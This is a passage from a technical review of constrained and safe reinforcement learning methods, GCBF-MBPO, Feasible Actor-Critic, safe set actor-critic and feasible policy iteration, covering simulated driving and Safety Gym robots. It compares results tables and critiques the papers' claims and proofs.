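Nine selected cases are weak evidence of safety, however. Ma and colleagues did not run CPO, MBPO or an ordinary controller on the same cases, so the test cannot show that the GCBF was responsible for the results. They report no violation distances for the car and do not say whether it used the fixed or the adaptive version. The policy ran within a larger driving system called integrated decision and control, which, according to *safe exp env*, supplied the main supporting techniques for the experiment. Such a system can include a safety shield that replaces an action likely to cause a collision, but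 the paper does not mention whether one was active.

The virtual traffic also removed two of the hardest parts of driving, because the car did not have to detect other vehicles with a camera or radar and the simulator could supply their intentions. When Lu and colleagues tested their controller on a wheeled robot among real pedestrians, the robot had to detect people within eight metres using a laser scanner and estimate their speeds. It reached its target without a collision, but they too illustrate a single run and give no collision rate.

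Later work has used recorded traffic to make evaluations more demanding without putting anyone at risk. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) compares ten learned policies, filtered through barrier functions, with human drivers recorded at a roundabout. The recordings cover 1,264 vehicles and 115 kilometres of driving in 112 time windows.

### Violations and prediction errors

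Ma and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that violations still happened, and none of the four averages in the table is zero. Yet they write in their introduction that a policy can learn to satisfy the constraints "without violating actual safety constraints", and they repeat the point for real-world constraints in the conclusion.

Both statements can be true if "actual" refers to physical cars. The researchers trained the method in simulation, where an intrusion harms nobody. But CPO was trained in the same simulator, so in this sense the claim does not distinguish the new method from CPO. If the claim means that a real car could learn this way without unsafe manoeuvres, the experiments do not support it, because the method reduced intrusions in simulation and was never trained on a road.

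Ma and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to the approximate policy update, but the prediction model probably contributes too, because it doesn't account for the fact that SUMO's vehicles can brake and speed up.

The conference version of the paper by Ma and colleagues adds this as a limitation, which the preprint does not list, and warns that the behaviour of real drivers would bring critical uncertainty. To address this, the researchers propose a worst-case constraint that would have to hold for every plausible movement of the other vehicles. It would guard against a driver who brakes suddenly, but it would leave the car fewer acceptable actions, and possibly none in dense traffic.

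## How does the work relate to Feasible Actor-Critic?

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan et al., 2021) appeared in May 2021, less than three months after the GCBF preprint, and five of its six authors had also worked on the GCBF paper. It also addresses infeasibility, but without a model. It places the GCBF paper among control-based methods, which need a model in advance and judge safety one state at a time. The GCBF covers only the next m steps, whereas Feasible Actor-Critic estimates all the future cost from a state.

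Feasible Actor-Critic also criticises solvers that need a hand-designed recovery step when no update satisfies the constraints. The criticism applies to Ma's own earlier GCBF method, which takes such a step.

### A limit for every starting state

The usual constraint in reinforcement learning limits expected cumulative cost, averaged over all starting states. Suppose the limit is 10, and a robot begins half its runs in an open space and half in a crowded one. A policy with an expected cost of 2 from the open start and 18 from the crowded start averages 10, so it satisfies the constraint even though its expected cost from the crowded start is far above the limit.

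Feasible Actor-Critic uses a statewise constraint instead. If v_C(s) is the expected discounted cost of a policy that starts from state s, the task is to

maximize J(π) subject to v_C(s) ≤ d for every feasible initial state s.

The policy with costs of 2 and 18 fails this test if a safer policy could bring the cost from the crowded start down to 10. If no policy can bring that cost below 12, the crowded start is infeasible and the constraint does not cover it. The aim is then to be as safe as possible from that state. Feasibility here depends on the limit d, so a feasible state may still lead to some violations.

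### A multiplier for every state

A Lagrange multiplier is a weight that turns a constraint into a penalty. Many constrained methods use one multiplier for the whole policy, which rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Feasible Actor-Critic needs a multiplier for each state, so it trains a neural network to output λ(s). The policy minimizes, and the multiplier network maximizes, the average over sampled states of

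−v(s) + λ(s)(v_C(s) − d),

where v(s) is the expected return from s.

The algorithm first adjusts the policy to raise the return and lower the weighted cost. It then raises the multiplier wherever the estimated cost exceeds d and lowers it wherever the cost is under d, though never below zero. Such alternating updates tend to oscillate, so in the obstacle-avoidance tasks the algorithm updated the policy every fourth training step and the multipliers every twelfth.

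In theory, the multiplier then indicates where a state lies:

| Multiplier | Expected cost from the state | Position of the state |
|---|---|---|
| zero | below d | inside the feasible region |
| positive and finite | equal to d | on the boundary |
| keeps growing | above d under every policy | outside the feasible region |

In the example, the cost from the crowded start exceeds the limit by 8, so that state's multiplier rises and makes the policy more cautious. The multiplier levels off if the cost can fall to 10, but if the lowest possible cost is 12, the excess never falls below 2 and the multiplier keeps growing. Eventually the penalty outweighs the reward, and the policy minimizes cost in that state without a separate recovery step.

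A real network never outputs an infinite multiplier, so Ma and colleagues chose a cutoff of 2, based on the relative size of the return and cost gradients. In one episode, the multiplier exceeded 2 while moving blocks obstructed the robot, which turned away and waited. The multiplier fell once the blocks moved on. The cost estimate alone could not have identified the infeasible state, because the estimate also exceeds the limit in feasible states while the policy is still poor. The researchers show only one episode from each of two tasks and do not measure how often the multiplier classifies states correctly.

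### How the two methods differ

| | GCBF-MBPO | Feasible Actor-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Model | equations specified by hand | none |
| Constraint | limits h after m steps, relative to h now | limits expected discounted cost over all future steps |
| Solver | linear approximations within a trust region | alternating updates of the policy and multiplier network |
| When the constraint cannot be met | recovery step for the whole policy; the adaptive version also loosens α | growing penalty in the states concerned |

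Ma and colleagues write the GCBF condition for each state but average its gradient over sampled states. Feasible Actor-Critic also averages over states, but first multiplies each state's excess cost by that state's own multiplier. A state well within the limit has a multiplier near zero, so it cannot offset a dangerous one. In this respect, the later method follows its per-state constraint more closely.

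The GCBF method uses a model to predict violations, an advantage over Feasible Actor-Critic, which has to learn from recorded costs. When violations persist, the GCBF method's adaptive α relaxes the constraint, whereas Feasible Actor-Critic's multiplier network strengthens the penalty.

### What "statewise" safety allowed

A statewise constraint does not require safety at every time step. The researchers tested Feasible Actor-Critic on two Safety Gym tasks, Point-Button and Car-Goal, in which a simulated robot collects rewards while avoiding obstacles. Each dangerous action counts as 1 toward a limit of 100 per 1,000-step episode, so up to 10% of actions can be dangerous.

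To convert this rate into a limit on discounted cost, they assume that dangerous actions are spread evenly over time. With a discount factor of 0.99, this gives d = 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. If the actions are not evenly spread, the limit can be much weaker. A robot that acted safely for 230 steps and dangerously at every step after that would have a discounted cost of about 9.9 from its starting state, which is within the limit. The algorithm partly guards against this by training on states from whole episodes, not just their beginnings.

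The three baselines were CPO and two methods with a single multiplier, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian. An episode counted as dangerous only if more than 10% of its actions were dangerous.

| Task and method | Dangerous actions | Dangerous episodes in 100 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Button: Feasible Actor-Critic | 6.4% | 3 | 17.1 |
| Point-Button: CPO | 13.2% | 73 | 25.7 |
| Point-Button: TRPO-Lagrangian | 10.5% | 52 | 18.8 |
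| Point-Button: PPO-Lagrangian | 11.1% | 66 | 20.5 |
| Car-Goal: Feasible Actor-Critic | 6.1% | 8 | 7.5 |
| Car-Goal: CPO | 16.7% | 77 | 18.6 |
| Car-Goal: TRPO-Lagrangian | 12.3% | 69 | 12.5 |
| Car-Goal: PPO-Lagrangian | 9.8% | 47 | 11.0 |

Feasible Actor-Critic had far fewer dangerous episodes than the baselines, but also the lowest return in both tasks. In Car-Goal, its return was 60% lower than CPO's.

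The pattern fits the argument against average constraints. With TRPO-Lagrangian, the estimated costs in Point-Button clustered around the limit, with about half the sampled states above it. But the baselines exceeded even the average limit in five of the six cases, while Feasible Actor-Critic stayed well below it. A baseline with a stricter average limit, say 6%, might also have had few dangerous episodes. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the statewise constraint.

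The researchers did not test Feasible Actor-Critic against the GCBF method. The GCBF method needs equations of motion, which they did not have for the Safety Gym robots. They did have equations for the simulated intersection, but they did not run Feasible Actor-Critic there. Readers cannot rank the two methods from the published results, because one set measures intrusions on a safe distance and the other counts dangerous actions.

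### Can a stricter constraint earn more reward?

According to Theorem 8 of the Feasible Actor-Critic paper, every policy that meets the statewise constraint also meets the average one, because if the cost is at most d from every starting state, the average is at most d. The argument requires every starting state to be feasible, since the statewise constraint exempts infeasible ones.

Theorem 9 then states that, under further assumptions, the best policy under the statewise constraint earns at least as much reward as the best policy under the average constraint. But by Theorem 8, every policy that satisfies the statewise constraint also satisfies the average constraint, so the best policy under the statewise constraint cannot earn more. The two policies must therefore earn the same reward where both theorems apply.

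Equality does not hold in general. In the earlier example, suppose the robot earns a return of 5 at a cost of 2 from the open start. From the crowded start, it can earn either 12 at a cost of 18 or 8 at a cost of 10. The average constraint allows it to earn 12 there, for an average return of 8.5. The statewise constraint limits it to 8, for an average return of 6.5.

The proof of Theorem 9 also relies on an incorrect lemma, according to which minimizing a jointly convex function over one variable leaves a concave function of the other. The result is actually convex. For example, minimizing x² + y² over y leaves x². A later inequality in the proof depends on concavity, so the proof does not establish the theorem.

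The lower returns in Safety Gym are to be expected from a stricter constraint. But in three other tasks, where simulated robots walked under a speed limit, Feasible Actor-Critic earned the highest average return. The theorem cannot explain a strictly higher return, and two of the three leads were well within the variation between runs. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm Feasible Actor-Critic builds on, may also have helped, because it reuses old experience and the baselines do not.

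### Independent tests

*Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) removed that difference by building all the methods it compared on the same underlying algorithm. The most useful comparison is between Feasible Actor-Critic and a method with a single multiplier, because it isolates the effect of the multiplier network. The cost rate is the percentage of time steps after training that have a violation.

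| Task | Cost rate, single multiplier | Cost rate, Feasible Actor-Critic | Return, single multiplier | Return, Feasible Actor-Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot with speed limit | 27.17% | 1.07% | 897 | 979 |
| Balancing a pole | 0.03% | 0.02% | 232 | 214 |
| Drone following a path | 5.77% | 6.33% | 241 | 218 |
| Safety Gym navigation | 2.47% | 1.84% | 12.3 | 9.7 |
| Robot arm pushing a cube | 6.28% | 3.48% | 0.77 | 0.92 |
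| Driving | 1.85% | 0.66% | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The multiplier network had the lower cost rate in five of the six tasks, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap in all but the walking and driving tasks. It also had lower returns in four tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that both methods, especially Feasible Actor-Critic, were sensitive to the learning rate of the multipliers. They recommend keeping that rate far below the policy's. Their method replaces the network with a fixed penalty and corrects each proposed action in up to 20 small steps. It had a lower cost rate than Feasible Actor-Critic in every task except driving.

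In a second test, with the cost limit set to zero, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) found in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that Feasible Actor-Critic generally gave up reward to keep costs low. In a separate task, two drones had to pass through a tunnel one at a time without hitting the walls or each other. Under Feasible Actor-Critic, they hit the wall and often broke the distance limits. Both research groups were presenting competing methods, so neither test is entirely neutral, but the loss of reward matches the original Safety Gym results.

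### Towards zero violations

By November 2021, Ma had identified a more basic weakness in limits on cumulative cost. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that an algorithm penalized only after dangerous actions must keep experiencing danger to keep learning what to avoid. They include Feasible Actor-Critic in this criticism.

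Their new method, safe set actor-critic, keeps the multiplier network but replaces the cumulative cost with a safety index φ. The index must satisfy

φ(sₜ₊₁) ≤ max{φ(sₜ) − η, 0},

where η sets how fast a positive index must fall. In the experiments η was zero, so a safe index had to stay at or below zero and a positive one could not rise. The index combines distance with closing speed. With the settings in the paper and a minimum distance of 1 metre, for example, an obstacle 2 metres away has an index of −2.96 if the gap is constant, but 1.04 if the gap is closing at 4 m/s.

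This combines ideas from both earlier papers. Like a barrier condition, the new constraint compares two moments and detects danger before a violation. It handles the delayed effect of an action by including speed in the index, whereas the GCBF looks m steps ahead. A network learns from recorded experience how actions change the index, so the method needs no equations of motion. The designer still has to write the index and ensure that some action can always satisfy the constraint.

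In four Safety Gym tasks, the trained policies had no violations after convergence, although some occurred early in training. At a simulated intersection, a cost rate of about 0.5% remained, which Ma and colleagues attribute to SUMO vehicles that occasionally drove into the controlled car after it had stopped. In the intersection test, they compared the method with CPO and the two Lagrangian baselines, but again not with GCBF-MBPO.

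### Separate goals inside and outside the feasible region

Li's group later stopped using the multiplier to judge feasibility. In *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) instead train a feasibility function that identifies the feasible region directly. The policy maximizes return inside that region and minimizes the feasibility function outside it to become safer. The GCBF recovery step also ignores reward, but for an entire policy update, whereas this method ignores it only in states outside the feasible region.

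Yang and colleagues prove that under this rule the feasible region never shrinks, the return never falls, and the policy converges to the best safe one. They report zero violations in tasks with few state variables and better results than existing methods in larger ones. Researchers still use the same division. *FAITH* (2026) treats states inside and outside the feasible region differently, and *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) defines a feasible set for each policy.

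The feasibility function becomes harder to learn as the policy improves. In *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) call this the safety paradox, a more formal version of the problem Ma described in 2021. Their feasibility function is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. With γ = 0.99, a state that is certain to lead to its first violation in exactly 100 steps has a value of 0.37, and a state that never leads to one has a value of zero.

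They prove an upper bound on the estimation error that grows with the variance of N. Under certain assumptions, a safer policy gives N a larger variance in infeasible states far from a violation, so the error bound is larger too. A larger bound does not prove that the actual error is larger, but they also measured the errors in four tasks and found them more widely spread when the training data contained fewer violations.

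To fix this, they train a second policy to find violations while staying close to the first. When more than 95% of sampled states appear feasible, the second policy collects half of the new data, and the algorithm reweights those samples to correct for their coming from a different policy. This raised the share of violating samples about tenfold in most tasks. Across 14 tasks, the method had the lowest average cost of the nine tested, and its return was nearly tied for the highest. Without the second policy, cost kept spiking until the end of training.

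The researchers intend this method for simulators, where deliberate violations cause no damage.
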